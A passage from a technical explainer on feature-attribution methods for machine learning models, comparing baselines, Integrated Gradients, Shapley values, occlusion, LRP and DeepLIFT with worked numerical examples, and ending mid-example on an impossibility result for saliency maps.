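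Another common baseline is the *mean* of each feature over a dataset, which compares the case with an average one. This solves the coding problem. If half the people in the dataset are men, the man is half a unit from the mean under either code, and gender contributes −5 both times. But as Chen and colleagues point out, someone who is half male and half female never occurs in the data. This does no harm in a linear model, because the output at the mean is also the average output, but in other models the output at such an input may be of little interest.

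Someone can also choose a particular *comparison case*, such as last year's figures or a similar customer who got a different result. Butler and colleagues mention a hospital patient whose predicted risk of Alzheimer's disease is higher than a standard patient's, where one might want to know which entries in the patient's records account for the gap. For the investor, last year's position might have been $100,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second. The first investment then contributes nothing, and the second contributes the whole increase of $10,000. This kind of explanation is the easiest to put into words, since both cases are concrete, but also the easiest to influence, because whoever picks the comparison decides which features can get any credit.

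The last option is a *distribution* of cases. The analyst calculates the contributions relative to each of many cases and averages them. Chen and colleagues explain its popularity by the difficulty of finding any single input that represents missing information. In a linear model the extra work changes nothing, because

average of wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of x′ᵢ)

and the result is the contribution relative to the mean. In a nonlinear model the two can disagree. For f(x) = x², suppose the comparison cases are −1 and 1, in equal numbers. Their mean is 0, so at x = 1 the feature contributes 1 relative to the mean. Relative to the distribution it contributes 0, because the model's output is 1 for every case in it. Even where the average contribution is the same, the separate results may be worth keeping. If a feature contributes +50 against half the cases and −50 against the rest, an average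 of zero hides both.

Using a distribution as the baseline also requires a choice, because somebody has to decide which cases to include. An investor's features will get different contributions depending on whether the investor is compared with all clients, clients of the same age or the firm's ten richest clients.

### The baseline inside standardised features

Sometimes the choice happens several steps before anyone thinks about explanations. Analysts usually standardise features before they train a neural network, so the model receives z = (x − μ)/σ in place of x, with μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation. If they later run gradient × input, the tool multiplies the gradient with respect to z, which is σ times the original one, by z itself:

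∂f/∂z · z = σ · ∂f/∂x · (x − μ)/σ = ∂f/∂x · (x − μ)

When inputs are standardized, the standard deviation cancels out of each feature's contribution but the mean remains, so a method with a nominal baseline of zero actually compares the input with the average case.

The two groups of investors in the discussion of standardised sensitivities can be used to check this. In group A, the sensitivities per standard deviation were $52,500 and $5,000. If the typical client is that group's average, the investor's standardised values are 0.02 and 1.6, so the contributions are $1,050 and $8,000. In group B, the sensitivities were $1,050 and $10,000. With the same averages, the standardised values are 1 and 0.8, and the contributions are again $1,050 and $8,000. The contributions agree because the groups have the same mean, even though the sensitivities differ.

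Higgs and colleagues put gradient × input and LRP in a separate family of "implicit-baseline" methods, where the method, rather than the user, sets the baseline. The same code can therefore use different baselines in different projects, depending on how the features are scaled. If one team standardises its features, its baseline is the average. If another rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1, its baseline is a case with the lowest value of every feature in the data, which may be absurd. If a third standardises incomes and ages but leaves on/off indicators as they are, it compares each applicant with someone of average income and age for whom every indicator is off. Nobody on that team chose this comparison, and readers of the scores would have to look up the preprocessing to discover it.

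### One prediction, four explanations

The clearest demonstration on a trained network comes from climate science. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) used 80 simulations of the Earth's climate from 1850 to 2100, all run with one climate model. The simulations have the same greenhouse gases but different random weather. They trained a small network to predict a year's global mean temperature, averaged over all the simulations, from one simulation's 10,512-point temperature map for that year. To do this well, the network has to pick out the warming that the simulations share and ignore passing events such as El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific. Its average error on ten simulations not used in training was 0.068°C.

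They then explained a single prediction, 15.4°C for one simulated 2022, relative to four baselines. They used Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast way of estimating Shapley values for neural networks. For any given baseline the two methods gave almost identical maps. Between baselines the maps differed a great deal:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the largest contributions were |
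|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

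The first map accounts for the Earth not being at freezing point, and Mamalakis and colleagues interpret it as showing the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. The second accounts for 2022 being warmer than the nineteenth century. The Himalayas stand out in the second map but hardly matter in the first. One likely reason is that the average temperature of high mountains is close to 0°C, so the difference from the first baseline, which the method multiplies, is small.

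The polar regions, by contrast, had warmed strongly since 1850–1880 but contributed almost nothing to the difference. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that the network learned not to rely on temperatures there because they vary so much from natural causes. When the network's sensitivity is very low, even a large departure contributes little. Similarly, the simulation had a strong El Niño pattern in 2025, but it does not appear on the third map.

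Another weakness of the zero baseline here is that the network's output for it is an extrapolation, since no map of zeros was in the training or test data. The meaning of zero also depends on the temperature unit. If the researchers had stored the temperatures in kelvins, a map of zeros would have represented a planet at absolute zero. Zero is still a very common default, and Mamalakis and colleagues say that geoscience papers typically don't discuss the baseline at all. They warn against comparing two methods that use different baselines, since any disagreement may come from the baselines rather than the methods.

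They believe that choosing a baseline is easier for classifiers, and that one baseline should suffice. The classes already supply the contrast ("a cat rather than a dog"), so the baseline only needs to be neutral, with no evidence for any class. Such an input is not easy to find. Tan points out that a black image may look empty to a person but still be highly informative to a network that separates black images from white ones. Tan proposes searching for the input that makes the network spread its probabilities as evenly as possible over the classes. On artificial datasets where Tan knew which features mattered, baselines close to this input gave the most accurate explanations.

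Tan's definition makes "neutral" measurable, but more than one input can satisfy it. A linear classifier with two classes and two features is equally undecided at every point on the line that separates the classes. Each of those points is a perfectly neutral baseline, but the choice of point changes how credit is divided between the features. Chen and colleagues are probably right to doubt that a neutral baseline always exists.

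### Older distinctions in statistics

Statisticians had run into the same ambiguity long before neural networks, because people who fit a regression nearly always want to know which variable matters most. The political scientist Christopher Achen separated several meanings of the question in his 1982 book *Interpreting and Using Regression*. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, summarises three of them:

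- *Theoretical importance* is the plain coefficient, which Achen thought appropriate if the variable has a natural scale.
- *Level importance* is the coefficient times the variable's mean. It measures how much the variable adds to the average level of the outcome.
- *Dispersion importance* concerns the spread of the outcome. Achen's measure for it is the standardised coefficient, which is the coefficient times the variable's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome.

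A fourth sense is about individual cases. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, credit Achen with the term *situational importance* for

βᵢxᵢ − βᵢE[Xᵢ]

where βᵢ is the coefficient and E[Xᵢ] the variable's mean. It is the difference between what the variable adds at its actual value and what it adds on average. In the terms used here, theoretical importance is local sensitivity, situational importance is the total contribution relative to the mean, and level importance is the total contribution of the average case relative to zero.

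All four can be calculated for the investor, again with the typical client as the average of group A:

| Sense of importance | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical (weight) | 1.05 | 10 |
| Level (weight × mean) | $103,950 | $2,000 |
| Dispersion (weight × standard deviation) | $52,500 | $5,000 |
| Situational (weight × departure from the mean) | $1,050 | $8,000 |

The dispersion row omits the division by the outcome's standard deviation, which is the same for both investments and so can't affect their order. Two rows favour the first investment and two favour the second. The level and situational rows add up to the contributions relative to zero, which are $105,000 for the first investment and $10,000 for the second. Almost all of the 91% that the first investment supplied in the original example is therefore something it also supplies to the average client.

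Achen didn't think the four were equally useful. According to Grömping, he criticised the widespread reporting of standardised coefficients because he thought dispersion importance was not usually of interest. Much later work nevertheless concentrates on dispersion, and on dividing the variance of the outcome among the variables. Grömping therefore sets level importance aside in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*. In the 2015 review, Grömping sensibly argues that the research question should determine which kind of importance to use, and adds that the many measures of importance still have no convincing theoretical basis.

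Štrumbelj and Kononenko prefer the situational version for explaining predictions, because people usually want to know how a particular value influenced a particular result. Their example is the model

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4

with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that both means are zero. At the input (1/2, 1/3), the first feature contributes 2 × 1/2 = 1 and the second contributes −3 × 1/3 = −1. The output is more sensitive to the second feature, but the two contributions are equally large. They also cancel, which leaves the prediction at 4, exactly the average. Somebody who saw only the output would have no reason to think that this case was unusual in any way.

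Widely used software now computes this formula as a standard result. Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended it to models whose features interact by using the Shapley value, a feature's average effect when it is added to every possible subset of the others. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, which is the same quantity as Achen's situational importance.

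## Measuring contributions when the model is not linear

For the manufacturer in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, spending on the foreign part is the product of the amount, the price and the exchange rate. Suppose the amount rises from 4 to 5 between two quarters, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Spending then rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. In a linear model the managers would multiply each change by its weight. A product has no fixed weights, but it does have local sensitivities, so they could try those:

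| | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 1 | 11 | 0.5 | |
| Change × sensitivity in the new quarter | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Change × sensitivity in the old quarter | 1 | 44 | 2 | 47 |

Neither total is close to 86, and the paper warns that no systematic choice of a single point would be good enough.

One problem is that a feature's slope can change as the feature itself changes. Averaging the slope between the baseline and the input fixes this. For f(x) = x² with a baseline of 0, the slope at x = 3 is 6, and 6 × 3 = 18, twice the output of 9. But the slope rises steadily from 0 to 6 between x = 0 and x = 3, so its average is 3, and 3 × 3 = 9. This is the right contribution because x is the only feature and must account for the whole output. Averaging also works for a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, such as x₁² + x₂.

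In a product, though, the slope for one feature also depends on the values of the others. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) show where this makes attribution difficult by writing the model as a Taylor series, a sum of terms built from powers and products of the features' changes. A term that involves only one feature belongs to that feature, but a term that involves several belongs to them jointly, and dividing it among them requires a choice.

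### Four methods and two small models

For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, the output is 2 at the input (4, 0.5) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the features' contributions have to account for a difference of 2. The local sensitivities at the input are 0.5 for x₁ and 4 for x₂.

*Gradient × input* multiplies each feature's value by its local sensitivity at the input:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here it gives 4 × 0.5 = 2 for x₁ and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for x₂. It needs the least computation of the four methods because it takes only one forward pass and one backward pass through the model, however many features there are.

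*Occlusion* sets one feature to its baseline value, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Replacing either factor with zero lowers the product from 2 to 0, so both scores are again 2. This method requires one model run per feature, plus one for the original input. For photographs, people often cover a whole patch at a time, and Ancona and colleagues show that the patch size strongly affects the result. In their example, only the larger patches produced heatmaps concentrated on the main subject.

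*Integrated Gradients* moves all the features together from the baseline to the input and averages the slopes met on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

At a fraction α of the way, the features are 4α and 0.5α. The slope for x₁ is therefore 0.5α, which averages 0.25 over the path, and the slope for x₂ is 4α, which averages 2. Multiplying each average slope by the distance its feature moves gives scores of 4 × 0.25 = 1 for x₁ and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for x₂. The scores are always complete, because the output change over each tiny step is the sum of every feature's slope times its movement, and the method adds up these amounts separately for each feature.

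For a real network, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that this takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output, so a gap between the two means that the computer used too few points.

The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a cost among the people who share a service. Start with every feature at its baseline value and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in some order. Credit each feature with the change in output when it switches, then average over all possible orders. If x₁ switches first, the product stays at 0, and x₂ gets the full 2 when it follows. In the other order x₁ gets the 2. The averages are 1 and 1. As a formula for n features,

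φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every subset of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* calls this version Baseline Shapley, since other versions use different rules for filling in the absent features.

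An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features, which means 1,024 runs for ten features and about a billion for thirty. Shortcuts exist for particular kinds of model, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees, but *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that an exact method that works for any model can't avoid this exponential growth in runs. Software can instead sample a few orders at random. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single order still takes 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

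All four scores multiply a feature's distance from the baseline by a slope, but they differ in where they take the slope. Ancona and colleagues show that even occlusion, which computes no derivatives, has this form, because the drop in output equals the distance times the average slope over that distance. If one factor in a product is squared, all four methods give different scores. For example, f = x₁² · x₂ has an output of 1 at (1, 1). Along the straight path from zero, the slopes are 2α² and α², which average 2/3 and 1/3. If the features are instead switched from 0 to 1 one at a time, the feature switched last gets the whole output, whichever order is used.

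| Method | Where the slope comes from | x₁ · x₂ at (4, 0.5), output 2 | x₁² · x₂ at (1, 1), output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | The input itself | 2 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Occlusion | The feature moves alone, with the others at their actual values | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | All features move together | 1 and 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Shapley value | The feature moves alone, averaged over which others have already moved | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

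Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on a fairly large class of models. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two methods match for sums of smooth functions that each depend on one feature, for products in which each feature appears once, and for sums that combine these two kinds of function. The manufacturer's spending is a product of this kind, so both methods credit about 8.6 of the increase to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which adds up to 86.

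### When gradient × input adds up

Gradient × input gave a total of 4 for an output of 2, and a total of 3 for an output of 1. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions explains both. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number t multiplies its output by tᵏ:

f(tx) = tᵏ · f(x)

Differentiate both sides with respect to t and then set t = 1. The result is

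Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = k · f(x)

The left side is the total of the gradient × input scores. The product x₁ · x₂ has degree 2, so its scores add up to twice the output, and x₁² · x₂ has degree 3, so its scores add up to three times the output. Unless the output is zero, the total equals the output only for functions of degree 1.

For a homogeneous function of positive degree k and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients equals gradient × input divided by k. This is because the gradient at a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at the input, and the average of αᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k. The function x₁² · x₂ has degree 3, so dividing its gradient × input values of 2 and 1 by 3 gives the 2/3 and 1/3 in the table.

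Some neural networks have degree 1, including ReLU networks whose biases are all zero. Each internal unit in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With zero biases, doubling the input doubles every sum, and therefore every unit's output and the final class score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* uses this property to prove that the gradient × input values add up to the output in such networks. By the argument above, gradient × input also equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. These results hold for the score but not for a probability computed from it, because doubling the score does not double the probability.

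Most networks do have biases, and these leave a remainder. Take a single unit, max(0, x − 3), at x = 5. Its output is 2, but its slope is 1, so gradient × input gives 5. The missing −3 is the bias. For a whole ReLU network with biases bⱼ, the paper proves the identity

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The proof treats the biases as additional inputs. Multiplying both the features and the biases by t multiplies the output by t, so Euler's theorem applies to the combined list of inputs.

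In a linear model, the second sum is the intercept, which is the same for every input. In a network, it varies with the input, because a bias counts only when the units between it and the output are active. The sum also includes constants not usually thought of as biases, such as the stored averages in batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal values. The paper reports that in practical networks these constants are often much larger than the explicit biases. Someone who treats gradient × input as a full account of the output may therefore overlook a large part of the calculation.

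### Passing credit back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and a related method called DeepLIFT work backwards through a network one layer at a time. LRP starts by giving the output unit a *relevance* equal to its own value. It then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ wⱼᵢxᵢ / (Σₖ wⱼₖxₖ + bⱼ) ] · Rⱼ

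Suppose a unit has a relevance of 8 and received 3 from one unit and 1 from another. Without a bias, those two units get relevances of 6 and 2. With a bias of 4, they get 3 and 1, and the remaining 4 goes to the bias, so that 4 never reaches a feature. The version that Ancona and colleagues study, ε-LRP, also adds a small number ε to the denominator so that it can't be zero.

DeepLIFT first runs the network on a baseline input and records the value of every unit. It then runs the network on the actual input and divides the difference between the two outputs among the units, in proportion to how much each unit's input to the next layer changed from the baseline. The biases appear in both runs and cancel, as the intercept did in the linear case.

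Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT both multiply a distance by a modified gradient. Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope of each unit's response at its current level z. ε-LRP replaces that slope with f(z)/z, where f is the unit's response function, and DeepLIFT replaces it with the average slope between the unit's baseline level and its current level. For a ReLU unit, f(z)/z equals the ordinary slope, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. In a ReLU network, ε-LRP is therefore equivalent to gradient × input.

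The saturated model 1 − max(0, 1 − x), at x = 2 with a baseline of zero, shows the advantage of DeepLIFT's average slope. As x goes from 0 to 2, 1 − x goes from 1 to −1 and its ReLU goes from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's average slope is ½. The two minus signs in the model cancel, and DeepLIFT gives x a contribution of ½ × 2 = 1, the whole change in the output. Gradient × input and ε-LRP both give 0.

DeepLIFT computes this in a single backward pass, where Integrated Gradients needs many. But average slopes, unlike exact derivatives, don't combine correctly when several routes lead from an input to the output, so DeepLIFT and LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. DeepLIFT also loses completeness in networks that multiply internal values, such as the LSTM networks once common for text. The form that Ancona and colleagues tested keeps the ordinary derivative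 for operations with several inputs, so it can count a product twice, as gradient × input does.

### Sharing a joint effect

In x₁ · x₂, neither feature has any effect when the other is zero. Occlusion assigns the full joint effect to each feature, which is reasonable if the question is what would be lost by removing that feature alone. The scores are misleading only if they are added up, because their sum exceeds the joint effect. The sum can also be too small. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of zero, while Shapley values give each one half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that Integrated Gradients is undefined for this input, because the slopes do not exist anywhere on the straight path from (0, 0).

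If the scores have to add up, the joint effect must be split. To isolate it for two features, subtract what each one does alone:

joint effect = f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, 0) − f(0, x₂) + f(0, 0)

The same idea extends to larger groups of features. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients divide interaction effects differently. The Shapley value always splits them equally among the features involved. Integrated Gradients, with a zero baseline, splits a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, so in x₁² · x₂ the first feature gets two thirds and the second gets one third.

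They think the exponents give the better answer. In their example, x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ at (2, 2), the output is 2¹⁰¹, a product of 101 twos, 100 of which come from x₁. Calling the features equal contributors seems "unsophisticated" to them. Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with 100/101 of the output.

The exponent in this argument, however, depends on how the feature is recorded. For example, x₁² · x₂ is the volume of a box with a square base, where x₁ is the side of the base and x₂ is the height. If both are one metre, Integrated Gradients gives the side 2/3 and the height 1/3. If the dataset lists the area of the base instead of its side, the model becomes area × height, and each gets 1/2. The Shapley value gives 1/2 in both cases because it only uses outputs at the actual and baseline values, which don't depend on how the base is recorded. But if the dataset lists the length and width of the base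 separately, both methods give 1/3 to each of the three measurements, so the base gets 2/3 in total. The methods' disagreement is therefore about whether to count the base as one thing or two, and the box's volume doesn't determine which is right.

Much of the theoretical literature tries to settle such questions with axioms, conditions that any reasonable method should meet. Four have wide support. Three are essentially the conditions in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's proof: completeness, a score of zero for features that the model ignores, and scores that add up when models are added together. The fourth is that no score should be negative if moving from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth models, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report a proof that any method meeting all four is an average over paths from the baseline to the input on which no feature moves back towards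 its baseline value. Integrated Gradients uses one straight path, and the Shapley value averages over all the paths that move one feature at a time. Both meet all four conditions, so choosing between them requires a further condition.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a symmetry condition, which requires that two features that are interchangeable in the model, with equal values and equal baselines, get equal scores. They claimed that Integrated Gradients was the only single-path method that met this condition. Critics then found other such methods, which follow the straight line from the baseline to the input whenever two features have equal values and baselines, and take a different path otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the theorem by also requiring that scores stay the same when a feature's unit or zero point changes, and they proved three further uniqueness results from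 different conditions. These results are sound, but how persuasive each one is depends on the condition it adds.

*Proportionality* is one such condition, and it favours Integrated Gradients. It requires credit to be proportional to the features' amounts when the output depends only on their sum. Suppose two partners put $9 and $16 into a pool that pays back the square root of the total, which is $5. Integrated Gradients credits them with $1.80 and $3.20, or 20 cents per dollar for each partner. The Shapley value credits them with $2 and $3, so the dollars from the partner who put in less appear to earn more, even though all dollars in the pool are alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the condition looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining a model.

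A condition called *demand monotonicity* favours the Shapley value. It requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where Integrated Gradients gives 1 and 0 and the Shapley value gives 1/2 and 1/2, and they call a preference between these "somewhat subjective". But raising x₁ to 4 triples the output to 3, and Integrated Gradients then gives 0 and 3, so the contribution of x₁ falls from 1 to 0. Under the Shapley value it rises from 1/2 to 3/2. Such a drop is a problem in fields where people know in advance which way a feature should push the result. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, counts monotonicity among the most important kinds of domain knowledge in finance, and reports that Baseline Shapley preserves two forms of it. A feature that never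 lowers the output when it switches from its baseline value to its actual value gets no negative score, and a feature that always adds at least as much as another never gets a lower score.

Each method violates a sensible rule that the other satisfies. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method, and the examples support them. Equal shares are easier to defend when the way a feature is recorded is arbitrary, and Integrated Gradients when the features are amounts of the same thing.

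How much the choice matters depends on the model. Feng and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated cases and compared the two sets of scores at 100 inputs. When the data came from a formula with no interactions, the differences were small but not zero, because the trained networks had not reproduced the formula exactly. The differences were larger, but still "not excessively big", for a second formula that included 0.5x₃x₄² and 2·max(x₅, x₆). Feng and colleagues recommend Baseline Shapley for tables of data, mainly because it also works on decision trees, which have no useful slopes to integrate. The formulas had only five and eight features, so the result may not hold for a model with thousands of interacting inputs.

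An explanation can also leave the joint effect unsplit. For x₁ · x₂, it could assign nothing to either feature alone and 2 to the pair. *Distributing Synergy Functions* proves that, under a few mild conditions, exactly one complete explanation of this kind exists. But it has an entry for every group of features, which means about a billion entries for thirty features.

### Testing scores on groups of features

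Ancona and colleagues proposed *Sensitivity-n*, a test of how attribution methods handle joint effects. A method passes for a given n if, for every group of n features, the scores add up to the drop in output when those features are set to zero together. For n = 1, this condition defines occlusion. When n is the total number of features, it is completeness relative to a baseline of zero.

For the model x₁ · x₂ at the input (4, 0.5), no set of scores can pass the test for every number n of removed features. Removing either feature alone lowers the output by 2, so each score must be 2 to pass for n = 1. Removing both features also lowers the output by 2, so the scores must add up to 2 to pass for n = 2. Occlusion passes only for n = 1, and Integrated Gradients only for n = 2.

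Ancona and colleagues state that gradient × input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT all pass the test at every size if and only if the model behaves linearly. Their proof assumes that any nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of the separate removals. That assumption isn't quite right, because x₁² + x₂ is nonlinear but has no such pair, and occlusion and Integrated Gradients both pass at every size on it. Gradient × input fails on it, so the statement about all five methods together still holds. Curvature in a single feature is a problem only for some methods, whereas interaction between features means that no method that gives one number per feature can pass at every size.

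Since no method could pass outright, they measured how close each came. For each input they drew 100 random groups of n features, with n running from one to about 80% of all the features. They then computed the correlation between a group's total score and the change in output when the group was removed, and averaged it over a thousand inputs from each dataset. The models were:

- two small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), each trained with four different response functions;
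- a small network for 32-by-32 colour photographs (CIFAR-10);
- Inception V3, a large image classifier of the time, on photographs in the style of ImageNet;
- a shallow network and an LSTM that judged whether film reviews were positive (IMDB).

Occlusion did best with very small groups of features, and its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew, in every experiment. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were better at capturing the effect of many features together. On an image of a zero, deleting pixels in order of their attributions lowered the class score faster at first with occlusion's ranking, but after about 20 pixels the score had fallen further with the ranking from Integrated Gradients. Part of the evidence for a zero is the empty middle. Changing any one pixel there hardly affects the class score, so occlusion gives each pixel a low attribution, but changing many of them at once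 lowers the score.

DeepLIFT's results were very close to those of Integrated Gradients except on the LSTM, which multiplies internal values. ε-LRP failed with response functions that are not zero at zero. The sigmoid, for instance, is about 0.5 near zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, and a few features get most of the credit. On the shallow text network, where each word contributed almost independently of its context, all five methods agreed, with nearly perfect correlations at almost every group size.

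Several features of the test limit what these results can show. A correlation does not change if all the scores double, so a method that counts every joint effect twice can still do well. The image data ranged from −1 to 1, and −1 was the blank background for the digits, so "removing" a pixel by setting it to zero turned it mid-grey. The models also date from 2017 or earlier, so the particular correlations are weak evidence about current models. The contrast between occlusion and Integrated Gradients should still hold for newer models, because it follows from the definitions.

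Later comparisons have not shown that one method is best. Deng and colleagues rewrote fourteen methods as Taylor series and found, on MNIST and ImageNet, that methods following more of their three principles performed better. Under one principle, credit for each interaction term goes only to the features involved. Both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value meet this requirement, so it doesn't determine whether to divide the credit in proportion to the exponents or equally. Krishna and colleagues, as cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six feature-scoring methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

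## Whether one kind of score can stand in for the other

Two methods can disagree about a prediction because one estimates contributions and the other estimates sensitivities. In a linear model, dividing a feature's contribution by its distance from the baseline gives its weight, which is also its sensitivity. The same division can give a very inaccurate sensitivity when the model is curved, even if it has only one feature.

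### One contribution, any slope

Take three functions of one feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Contribution of x | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4x − 3x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

A small increase in x raises x², leaves 2x − x² almost unchanged and lowers 4x − 3x². The contribution is 1 in all three cases, and another contribution method would not distinguish them. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that when a model uses only one feature, any complete method that assigns zero to unused features must assign the whole change in output, f(x) − f(x′), to that feature.

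Nor are these three functions special. For any number s, the function

(2 − s)x + (s − 1)x²

is 0 at x = 0, is 1 at x = 1 and has a slope of s there. A contribution of 1 is therefore compatible with every possible slope. Inferring in the other direction fails as well: c(2x − x²) has a slope of 0 at x = 1 whatever c is, and its contribution is c.

A contribution does fix the average slope between the baseline and the input, which is 1 for all three functions in the table. The slope at the input can differ from that average only as far as the curvature allows. If the slope changes by at most L per unit of x, and the input lies a distance d above the baseline, then

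|slope at the input − contribution/d| ≤ L·d/2

For 4x − 3x², L is 6 and d is 1, so the limit is 3. The slope is −2 and the average slope is 1, so the actual gap is also 3.

Moving the baseline closer to the input brings the contribution per unit closer to the slope. Relative to a baseline of 0.9, x = 1 contributes −0.17 to 4x − 3x², or −1.7 per unit, which is close to the slope of −2. But comparing the input with 0.9 reveals very little about what made up the output, because it is more or less the same as asking about small changes.

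### An impossibility result for saliency maps

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no score can measure both local sensitivity and total contribution, at least for piecewise linear models. This holds even though having many features allows many more ways to define a score. ReLU networks are piecewise linear because their inputs fall into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function with its own weights and intercept.

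Srinivas and Fleuret ask for two properties, completeness and *weak dependence*. Weak dependence is their version of local importance. It means that within one region, the scores depend only on that region's weights and intercept, so they are the same at every input there. The gradient has this property.

Unless all the weights are zero, scores that stay constant within a region can't satisfy completeness in its usual sense, because their sum is constant while the output changes from input to input. In the investment model, the same two scores would have to add up to $115,000 before the investor puts another dollar into the second investment and $115,010 afterward.

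That version makes the argument a bit too easy. The weights fail it only because they haven't been multiplied by the amounts, which is simple arithmetic. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore use a much weaker definition of completeness, which requires only that some fixed formula recovers the output from the scores and the input together. The formula may multiply each weight by its amount and add up the products.

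The obstacle now is the intercept. A linear model with D features has D weights and one intercept, or D + 1 parameters, but a saliency map has only D scores. Suppose another adviser's model has the same weights of 1.05 and 10 but adds a fixed bonus of $500. The two models predict $115,000 and $115,500 for the same investor, and no formula that uses only the weights and the amounts can return both predictions.

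A different set of D scores might mix the intercept in somehow. The general proof rules this out by counting:

1. By weak dependence, the method turns the D + 1 parameters of a region into D scores.
2. With fewer scores than parameters, two different linear functions must share the same scores.
3. By completeness, the formula must recover the right outputs for both functions throughout the region.
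4. The same scores and the same inputs give the same outputs, so the two functions would have to be identical, which contradicts step 2.

Step 2 needs a condition that the proof leaves out. Without it, a method could encode the intercept in one of the scores by alternating their digits, as 12 and 34 make 1324. Requiring the scores to vary continuously with the parameters rules this out, and the proof then holds. The gap hardly matters in practice, because nobody would want scores with interleaved digits.

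Srinivas and Fleuret list two exceptions. A network without biases has no intercepts to leave out. If the input and the baseline lie in the same region, the intercept cancels from the difference between their outputs, so the weights are enough. This second exception covers every purely linear model. They call both exceptions "corner cases", which is fair for large networks, where a baseline such as a black image will rarely share a region with the photograph.

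### A defect or a correct total

To show what the conflict looks like, Srinivas and Fleuret apply Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of (0, 0), to this function:

- x₁ + 3x₂ if both features are at most 1
- 3x₁ + x₂ if both features are above 1
- 0 otherwise

| Input | Slopes | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

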